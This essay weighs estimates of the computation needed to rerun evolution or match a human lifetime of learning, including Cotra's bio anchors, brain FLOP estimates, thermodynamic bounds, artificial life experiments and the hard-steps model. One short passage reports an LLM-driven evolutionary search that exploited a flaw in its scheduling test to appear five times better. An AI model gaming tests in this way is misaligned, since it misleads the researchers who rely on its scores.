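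- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution.

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil chose 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

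This is less of a physical limit than it sounds. Without the last two reductions, the total would be 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP, and those two are judgements about how wasteful nature is. The first of them is consistent with what we know about brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it spends 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP. That is 7,000 to 70,000 times the minimum if a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. (*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also argues, against an earlier claim, that the brain is far from the limit.)

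The most detailed simulation in the table, at 4 × 10^51 FLOP, would therefore use roughly all the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years, even on a perfectly efficient computer. Animals lived on a tiny fraction of that energy, so simulating a neuron in fine detail can take far more energy than the neuron itself uses.

### How can an upper bound be lower than the estimate?

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the energy efficiency of human computation. In one version, they divided the brain's energy use by the FLOP it performs, and in the other they used the energy in all of a person's food instead. They argued that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight, because most sunlight just warms the ground or the air, so the result should still be an upper bound. Their bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using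 the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's, and their best guesses are much lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

Cotra's 10^41 would be impossible if these really were upper bounds, but the method they describe gives a much higher figure. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP. That is about three million times their figure of 6 × 10^40, so their calculation, in a spreadsheet called *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, must depend on more than the Earth's energy and the brain's efficiency.

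Further reductions are sensible because animals get only a small share of the sunlight. But each reduction adds another estimate, and the product is an upper bound only if every estimate is deliberately generous. Plants and algae store about 4 × 10^21 joules a year, a thousandth of what the Earth absorbs. If animals use a tenth of this, and a twentieth of their share goes to their nervous systems, those nervous systems would perform 10^33 FLOP a year at the human brain's efficiency, or 6 × 10^41 in 600 million years. If the two fractions were a hundredth and a fiftieth, the total would be 2 × 10^40. Cotra's figure lies between these results, and nobody knows the fractions well enough to say which result is closer to the truth.

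Ahuja and Schmidt's bounds are within a factor of about six of Cotra's estimate, a small difference for estimates like these. The agreement doesn't strongly confirm the results, because both methods rely on the assumption that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the right figure were 10^17, both bounds would rise a hundredfold, and so would Cotra's estimate if the extra operations applied to worm synapses too. Ahuja and Schmidt also published their work as an unpolished draft and called the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird".

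### What does one brain perform?

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith's main calculation starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and about once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, which might be very hard to write.

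Ahuja and Schmidt describe Carlsmith's estimates as running from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The top number is an upper bound based on how many bits a 20-watt brain could erase each second if it worked at Landauer's limit. This equals its FLOP per second only if each FLOP erases one bit.

Some later research on single neurons suggests higher numbers. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. They needed a network of five to eight layers with millions of parameters. Running one of these for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using a different design with fewer than 10,000 parameters. At two operations per parameter every millisecond, simulating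 the whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Both results are above Carlsmith's range, but they are for the harder task of reproducing each neuron's output to the millisecond. A machine could do what a brain does without that precision, just as a pocket calculator does sums without imitating a person's neurons. The second result also shows how unstable such estimates are, because a better imitation of the same neuron reduced the computation by a factor of several hundred.

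### From one brain to the lifetime anchor

Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to grow into an adult at the peak of their productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Choosing a different age makes little difference, since stopping at 18 would cut the total by less than half.

Cotra didn't expect engineers to build systems that learn as efficiently as a child, so she set the median of her lifetime anchor at 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times higher than this estimate. She had four reasons for raising it.

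First, AI systems that were not close to being transformative already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

A model less efficient than the brain uses more computation per second and, less obviously, also needs more training data. If it needs ten times as much computation per second as a brain, it probably has about ten times as many parameters, and so needs nearly ten times as much data to train them. The total training computation then rises almost a hundredfold.

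The third reason came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra and had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing.

Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects or language. Programmers may be able to build these into a model, though this may take some trial and error. Otherwise, the model may need extra computation to learn them.

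Cotra chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily" and allowed for a wide range around it. She then ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, reasoning that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to about 10^28. The last factor of ten therefore comes from what companies had not achieved by 2020 rather than from evidence about the brain.

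### Beside today's training runs

Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on X, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that one of the largest models, Claude Mythos, took about 10^27 operations.

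The table puts these next to the biological estimates, from largest to smallest.

| What the figure covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Evolution, most detailed neuron model (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4 × 10^51 |
| Evolution, energy bound (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Evolution, very simple neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^44 |
| Evolution, groups of neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10^41 |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | 10^41 |
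| Evolution, upper bound from the brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10^40 |
| Evolution, upper bound from the body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 |
| Evolution, best guesses from energy use (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 |
| Lifetime anchor (Cotra) | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 |
| Training Claude Mythos (Greenblatt's guess) | 10^27 |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 (McCandlish) | under 10^26 |
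| Training GPT-4, released in 2023 (estimate by the research group Epoch) | 2 × 10^25 |
| One human brain for 32 years (using Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 to 10^26, centred on 10^24 |
| Training AlphaStar, 2019 (Cotra) | 10^23 |

AI companies can now train a model with as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up. A training run of 10^26 FLOP equals about 100 lifetimes at the central estimate of the brain's computation, and one lifetime even if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s. If these models still learn less efficiently than a child, a lack of computation probably isn't the only reason.

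Matching evolution's computation is still far from feasible. Cotra's estimate is 10^15 times as large as a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and even Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are at least 10^11 times as large. No plausible correction to the number of worms or the computation per synapse would make up the difference.

### What the numbers measure

At 10^25 FLOP per second, Cotra's worms would perform as much computation as GPT-4's entire training run in about two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt take this as a reason to distrust the comparison, since judging by FLOP alone, GPT-4 should be about as capable as a nematode. Cotra made a similar point about AlphaStar. It used less computation than evolution performed in a second, so by FLOP alone it should have been only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

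A FLOP count of neurons measures how much computation a computer would need to replace those neurons, at whatever level of detail the person counting has chosen. It doesn't measure how much searching evolution did. A population of 10^21 genetically identical worms whose offspring never mutated would perform the full 10^41 FLOP in 600 million years without evolving. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, and they have evolved for billions of years, but they add nothing to the count because they have no neurons. Baum argued that some of evolution's progress towards intelligence came before nervous systems, in how genomes are organised.

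Even in animals that do evolve, more FLOP doesn't have to mean more progress. In MacKay's model of selection, the number of useful bits that a population gains per generation doesn't depend on the size of the population. A thousand times as many worms would perform a thousand times as many FLOP and, in that model, gain information no faster. (A larger population does have one real advantage, which is that rare helpful mutations turn up sooner.)

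The count also covers only the animals' nervous systems, leaving out their bodies and the world they lived in. Sempere criticises this omission in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

The figure for a lifetime has a similar weakness. It is a rate of computation multiplied by a number of seconds, so an hour of sleep counts as much as an hour of school. A child who spent ten years staring at a blank wall would perform about as many FLOP as one who spent them learning to read.

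## Would rerunning evolution on computers cost more or less?

The usual figure of about 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of how much computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution. Engineers who wanted to repeat the result on computers would need a different amount. They would have to simulate things that evolution already had, such as a planet, but they could also skip much of what evolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the figure don't say which of these two quantities they are correcting.

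### Paying for a world

Simulated neurons need an environment to respond to. Sempere gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Evolution's environment was the Earth, and the 10^41 FLOP estimate doesn't include the computation needed to simulate it.

Sempere suggests the video game Minecraft as a substitute that needs little computation, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds, the length of time in Cotra's estimate, takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or one part in 20 trillion of the total. Simulating the weather for the same period would take about as much. The program Ahuja and Schmidt describe simulates a day of weather in 25 minutes with about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so 10^16 seconds of weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Their own estimate is higher, at 4 × 10^29 FLOP, because it assumes that a supercomputer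 runs at full speed for the whole period.

These worlds may be too coarse. That weather program divides the planet into cells about 10 km wide, and a worm would spend its whole life inside one. If the world instead got as much computation as all the worms' nervous systems, the total would double, and each plot of 10 by 10 metres would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough to run a detailed video game. But each plot contains about 200 million worms, which leaves 10^4 FLOP/s to simulate everything that one worm touches and smells. Giving every worm even a weak graphics card, running at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

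Simulating a worm's surroundings surely takes less computation than that, since *C. elegans* has only about 60 sensory neurons and would miss most of what a graphics card can draw. The computation needed for an animal's surroundings also doesn't have to grow with its brain. A better card, at 10^13 FLOP/s, uses a billion times as much computation as a worm's nervous system, but only 1% as much as a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. So Sempere's objection matters a great deal if the rerun simulates mostly worms, but very little if it simulates mostly animals with large brains.

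*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and counts molecules. It argues that neurons have no special status in evolution, because selection acts on whole organisms, and a heart or a gut can decide whether an animal survives just as a brain can. It allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^60 FLOP. (The post prints 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo.)

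The post is right that evolution didn't run on neurons alone, but a rerun doesn't have to include every molecule. Engineers can replace digestion with a rule that eating adds energy and lose nothing they care about, though they can't simplify the brain that way because its abilities are what they are trying to produce. Even 10^60 is far too low for a real simulation of molecules, which usually has to recalculate every atom's position about 10^15 times per simulated second.

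Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. They suggest artificial environments that reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, which could take as little computation to run as a program that checks proofs. But such environments might produce only good theorem provers. Nobody knows how simple an environment can be and still produce general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question and gave up, partly because an answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have done rather than on what it did.

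### Bodies and a space of designs

Jennifer Lin argues in *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022) that a rerun would also have to simulate animals' bodies, connecting brains to their surroundings through senses and limbs so that selection could act on what the brains do. Lin expects virtual-reality technology to be good enough for this, although the simulation might take a significant share of the computation.

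Evolving real robots would avoid the computation needed to simulate physics, but the robots would have to live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the robots might take millions of years to repeat important steps in evolution, and engineers would first have to build robots that can survive and reproduce in the wild.

Lin's more serious worry is about choosing which brain designs to search. Someone has to set this range before a program can evolve brains. If the range is too narrow, it may not contain general intelligence, and if it is too wide, the search may never find it. Evolution's range included brains with many feedback loops, complicated rules for how neurons affect one another, and wiring that changes during life. Lin doesn't think we know how to define a range that includes such brains and that a computer can still search.

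A commenter attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions, in a summary that Lin accepted. Lin put the chance that the brain has some "special sauce" that a rerun would miss at about 50%, Cotra put it at 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Language models have since become very capable without brain-like wiring, which makes a special architecture seem less necessary. But people designed those models and trained them on human text, so their success doesn't show that a blind search would find a good design.

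This worry differs from Sempere's because more computation might not solve it. If the range of designs includes none with general intelligence, 10^48 FLOP will fail just as 10^41 will.

### Where evolution wasted effort

On the other side, natural selection was never trying to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which this made it slow:

- A cleverer brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a dangerous place, an animal may die before its ability to learn pays off.
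- Much of selection goes into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Evolution gets stuck on designs that no small change improves, where an engineer could notice the problem and add easier intermediate tests.
- The same lethal mutations keep turning up, and selection doesn't use what one mutation's effects suggest about similar ones.

They also correctly mention that engineers needn't reinvent the chemistry of metabolism, because computers run on electricity. But this can't reduce the estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which covers only the time since the first neurons. Lethal mutations also waste less computation than they seem to, because an embryo that dies before it has a brain adds almost nothing to a count of neural computation.

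Simulating fewer animals could save much more computation. Cotra points out that the number of animals depends on how many a habitat can feed, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. In *C. elegans*, each letter of the genome has about a three in a billion chance of mutating in each generation. Among 10^10 worms, every possible change to a single letter would turn up about ten times per generation. Cutting the population from 10^21 to 10^10 would reduce the worms' computation from 10^41 to 10^30 FLOP without losing any of these changes.

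A smaller population would miss some combinations of mutations. Two particular mutations occur together in about one new worm in 10^18. That happens about a thousand times per generation among 10^21 worms, but only once in 100 million generations among 10^10. If the path to intelligence included steps that needed two new mutations at once, at least part of the huge population was useful.

The saving also stops once brains get large. Suppose that since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 100,000 of them were alive at any time, each with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 6.5 million years they would have performed 2 × 10^34 FLOP, far more than the reduced worm population would. Earlier apes and monkeys would add to this. So even a rerun that followed only our own ancestors for its last stretch would take over 100 million times as much computation as a training run of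 10^26 FLOP, unless engineers found further savings.

A better measure of success might reduce the computation needed. Cotra notes that fitness in nature is a very noisy signal, and that an artificial environment could test the desired behaviour more cleanly. Suppose animals have one surviving offspring on average, with a variance of one due to luck. The average over *n* lives is then uncertain by 1/√*n*, so reducing the uncertainty to 1% takes 10,000 lives. A test that measured an ability directly could detect a 1% improvement with far fewer lives.

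But someone has to design the test, and a search can find programs that pass it without having the ability it is meant to measure. Survival is a noisy test, but it is hard to cheat.

Shulman and Bostrom say they can't estimate how much computation engineers could avoid in total, which "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from 10^41, that would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The highest total is ten billion times a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while a desktop computer could perform the lowest in a few hours. Cotra also expected engineers to be more efficient than evolution, but left the estimate centred on 10^41 to compensate for computation it might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors.

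### Evolution and gradients on the same task

One source of savings is open to measurement, because several researchers have given evolutionary and gradient methods the same job.

The largest gap comes from training a language model from scratch. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made evolution strategies much faster by giving the mutants a simple mathematical structure, so that a graphics processor (GPU) could test many of them together. They used up to 1,048,576 mutants per step to train a small network to predict text one character at a time. This took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a network by backpropagation on batches of the same size, and the error was slightly lower, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58.

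The 180-fold difference in time doesn't measure the effect of the training method alone, because the two networks had different designs and the one trained by backpropagation used a basic version of gradient descent. The evolutionary method probably performed far more than 180 times as many operations. The ratio would be about 22,000 if each mutant processed one passage, while backpropagation processed 16 and used three times as many operations on each. The evolutionary method could still take only 180 times as long, because backpropagation's batch of 16 passages leaves most of a GPU idle.

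The gap nearly closes when researchers start from a pretrained model and train it on reward. The usual gradient method is GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that evolution strategies can match GRPO's accuracy. With *P* parameters and texts of length *L*, GRPO took 8 × 80 × 63 × 8 × *PL* FLOP, for 80 steps of about 63 questions with eight answers each. Evolution strategies took 2 × 100 × 30 × 200 × *PL* FLOP, for 100 rounds in which 30 mutants each answered 200 questions. That is 3.7 times as much as GRPO, and a run of 300 rounds took 11 times as much.

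| Task | Cost of evolution relative to the gradient method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch (Sarkar and colleagues) | About 180 times the GPU-hours | Evolution slightly better |
| Training pretrained models on reward (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*) | 3.7 times the FLOP, or 11 times for the longer run | About equal |
| Training a pretrained model on an arithmetic puzzle (Sarkar and colleagues) | Same hardware and time | Evolution better, 35% against 23% |

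Evolution did better than GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle partly because it needs less memory. One GPU could generate 1,024 answers at a time with evolution, but only 64 with GRPO. The type of model used also suits evolution. Sarkar and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally on more conventional models.

It makes sense that gradient methods have a smaller advantage over evolutionary methods in reward training than in pretraining. Gradient methods gain most from the right answers in pretraining text. In reward training, GRPO, like the evolutionary method, uses only a score for each whole answer. A pretrained model also needs only small adjustments, whereas evolution had to start from almost nothing.

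We can't infer from these ratios how much gradients would reduce the computation needed for a full rerun, because the models were either tiny compared with a brain or had already learned most of what they needed. Engineers may also be unable to calculate a gradient for the whole process, from a genome through a growing brain to a count of offspring. But the measurements suggest that most of a 25-order-of-magnitude reduction would have to come from something other than gradients.

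A language model can also improve on blind mutation by proposing the changes. Researchers often compare this kind of evolutionary search with asking the model for many independent attempts, allowing each method the same number of proposals. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that these comparisons give the evolutionary searches 4.6 to 7.2 times as much computation. When both methods get the same amount of computation, evolutionary search wins less often, although it was still improving when the runs ended and independent attempts had stopped improving.

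The same paper describes a search that exploited a flaw in its test. On a transaction-scheduling task, one evolutionary method appeared to do five times as well as sampling at equal cost. When the researchers checked whether the winning programs had scheduled all the transactions, the advantage fell to 2%.

### What has evolved inside computers?

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) traces evolution experiments on computers back to 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli worked with patterns of numbers that copied themselves and could merge. In the early 1990s, Thomas Ray's Tierra filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that copied themselves using their neighbours' code.

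In Avida, a later system, success on a hard problem depended heavily on rewards for solving easier ones first. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that a fairly complicated logical operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the complicated one did.

The early results caused great excitement. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) quotes a prediction that artificial life would be "the most significant historical event since the emergence of human beings", but also says that the field rarely deals with higher-order thinking. Its main ambition has been open-ended evolution, in which new and more complex forms keep appearing. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to define this, because they usually have to choose in advance what to measure,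 and real novelty may appear elsewhere.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest recent experiments, described in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Over 60,000 simulated animals lived on a grid of about a million squares, where they had to find water, energy and material for offspring. The animals had no reward function. The first ones had small neural networks with random weights, and offspring inherited mutated copies of their parents' networks. The animals evolved to make long trips inland for food, to forage by sight, and to kill others and eat what they had been carrying. Some of these behaviours appeared reliably only in large worlds.

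None of this comes close to general intelligence, and the networks had no memory, so an animal couldn't learn anything during its life. The experiment was also tiny compared with evolution. With at most 25,000 parameters per animal and two million time steps, the networks performed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which Cotra's worms would perform in less than a billionth of a second. A modern GPU can do that in under a minute, but the largest runs took about ten hours, so most of the time was probably spent simulating the world and moving data around. We would expect this from Sempere's objection when brains are small.

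It is also close to the 10^16 FLOP that would be enough if engineers could cut the computation needed by 25 orders of magnitude. So if cuts that large are possible, researchers haven't yet found the right world, animals and test. The results are much weaker evidence about cuts of five or ten orders of magnitude, because nobody has run an experiment as large as those would require.

Some researchers no longer try to evolve minds from nothing. TerraLingua and *OpenLife* (2026) instead use language models as agents, which could already reason and use language when the experiments began because they had learned from human text. *OpenLife* reports that its agents rewrote their own identities, formed social ties and altered their surroundings.

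## Does our own existence make evolving intelligence look too easy?

The estimates so far are all based on one planet where intelligence evolved. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

The bias could make us greatly underestimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. Suppose only one in a trillion planets with simple animals ever produces an intelligent species. At 10^41 FLOP per attempt, engineers who started again after each failure would need about 10^53 FLOP to get one success.

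We can't learn from our own ancestry whether we live in such a world. If intelligence requires neurons, every intelligent species will find neurons in its past, whether they evolve on most planets or almost none. Traits that intelligence doesn't require, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of echolocation, are more informative. Suppose we at first think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. We could have existed without echolocating animals, so finding them on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

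### Two ways to reason about existing

Philosophers disagree about whether our mere existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

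Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Being in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you look at your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at 50% for each.

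On the first assumption, our existence is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is easy or hard.

The Self-Indication Assumption very strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life in the hard world, the easy world has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, and our existence raises the odds of the easy world by the same factor. Even if biologists found evidence favouring the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy world.

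The assumption makes evolving intelligence look easy only up to a point. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would arise on a planet as old as ours, and earlier ones might have colonised the Earth before we appeared. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that advanced civilisations run simulations containing huge numbers of observers like us. Once civilisations are common enough to use most of the available resources for these simulations, additional civilisations add few observers. The assumption is therefore compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not with it evolving as rarely as on one planet in 10^1000.

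Many people object to settling a question about biology with so little biology. The assumption also implies that if you give any chance to there being infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. One reader of Shulman and Bostrom replied that the mistake is assigning probabilities to infinities so casually. *Antropocentric Bias* points out that similar reasoning works for objects, since a green ball of unknown origin more likely came from the larger of two groups of green balls. That makes the reasoning less mysterious, but it doesn't settle whether your existence is like drawing a ball. I wouldn't base a forecast on this reasoning, and the evidence below matters most to people who wouldn't either.

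### Octopuses, crows and elephants

For us to exist, intelligence had to evolve once, in our own line. We could exist without other clever animals, so the octopuses and crows Moravec pointed to are evidence in the same way as bats.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes and earthworms descend from it too. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate by sight. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. One review that Shulman and Bostrom cite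 puts them on a level with the non-human great apes.

So it can't have taken astonishing luck to get from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use, at least on Earth. But there are several places where luck could still be hiding:

- **In the shared ancestor.** It already had neurons, which may have been extremely hard to evolve. It may also have had some useful feature that nobody has noticed. Eyes are a warning here. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.
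- **In shared surroundings.** If birds and mammals could evolve large brains only because an asteroid killed off most dinosaurs, crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as we did. Octopuses are less open to this objection.
- **In the design of the brain.** A chess program can beat any human at chess and still be no use as a starting point for general intelligence. An octopus's brain might be a dead end in the same way.
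- **In the last stretch.** No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence may stop others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, and may have driven Neanderthals to extinction. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that nearly every ability behind our technology, including tool use and passing on learned behaviour, exists in other animals to a lesser degree. Still, we can't know how many other species would have reached our level if humans hadn't come first. Clever animals are therefore good evidence about how hard it is to evolve from worm-level to crow-level intelligence, but much poorer evidence about getting from there to human level.

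### The hard-steps model

The dates of evolution's main events are also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, compared with how long a planet stays habitable. If it usually took far less time, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it took about the same time, that would be a coincidence, since the lifetime of a star has no obvious connection to biology. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that most habitable planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it must evolve before the planet stops being habitable, which is why we appeared fairly late.

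Carter suggested that evolution had to get through one or more hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the time available. A harder step is less likely to happen in time, but if it does, its difficulty hardly affects when. For example, suppose you enter a lottery every day for a year and win once. Your win is equally likely to have come on any day of the year, whether the odds were one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

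The same goes for evolution. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.6 billion years, and intelligence needs step A and then step B. A takes 56 billion years on average, and B takes 56 trillion. The chance of A happening in time is about one in ten, and the chance of B is one in ten thousand. Both happen in the right order on about one planet in 200,000. On those planets, A and B each take 1.9 billion years on average, which leaves another 1.9 billion at the end. If B were a million times harder, only one planet in 200 billion would succeed, but the average times on the successful planets would be the same.

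When *n* hard steps all finish within the habitable period, each step and the time left over take an average of 1/(*n* + 1) of that period. Easy steps still take less time. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, which take between 0.01 and 100 hours each on average. In one successful run, the two shortest times were 0.005 and 0.087 hours, while the other three were all between 0.25 and 0.32, too close together to tell which lock was the 100-hour one.

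The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for about another billion. If the typical gap between hard steps is about as long as the time left, there were four or five of them. Carter originally allowed only one or two because he thought the Earth had much longer left. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

The model also limits how many hard steps there can have been. If evolution finishes *n* hard steps within a habitable period *T*, the chance that it finishes them by an earlier time *t* is

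$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

With 1.1 billion years left, *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6. The chance of finishing as early as we did is then 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and about three in ten billion for 100. So evolution very probably didn't need a long series of lucky steps. But the model puts no limit on how hard each step was, and a single step could make intelligence arbitrarily rare.

It also can't detect a step that evolution gets only one chance at. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly and easily, but that most early designs can never lead to human-level intelligence, and that the first to appear keeps the others from evolving. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, but the dates of evolutionary steps on the planets that did would look ordinary.

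### Did the Earth hold evolution back?

Mills and colleagues surveyed the proposed hard steps and took the five most popular: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This appears to fit the model well, since five hard steps in 5.6 billion years should average 0.93 billion years apart.

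The gaps are more regular than the model predicts. It predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. On any one planet, chance would make them very uneven. With five steps, the shortest of the six gaps would average about 0.16 billion years and the longest 2.3 billion. Researchers have also used even spacing as a test for choosing the steps, so we should expect the steps they favour to be evenly spaced.

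Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. The usual evidence that a step was improbable is that it happened only once, but we might see only one case for other reasons. The first success may have taken up the available niche or changed the environment so much that nothing could repeat it, or other cases may have died out without trace. For example, the ancestors of plants captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this event was unique. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

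Mills and colleagues think we appeared so late because the atmosphere took so long to gain enough oxygen. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals probably couldn't evolve until oxygen levels rose either. If oxygen was bound to build up slowly once photosynthesis had started, our evolution could have been likely even though it happened late. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but they suggest a test. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

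Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any one step might well have waited for the right conditions. But he sees no reason why such waits should be about equal to one another, or to the time the Earth has left, unless several steps were hard. He also asks why the universe looks empty if planets like ours readily produce people. According to *A Lonely Universe* (2022), two-thirds of the known Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, by two billion years on average. Something would have to stop nearly all civilisations after they reach our stage. Mills and colleagues note that astronomers have searched for only a tiny fraction of the possible signals from the sky. This explains why we haven't heard from anyone, but not why nobody has come here.

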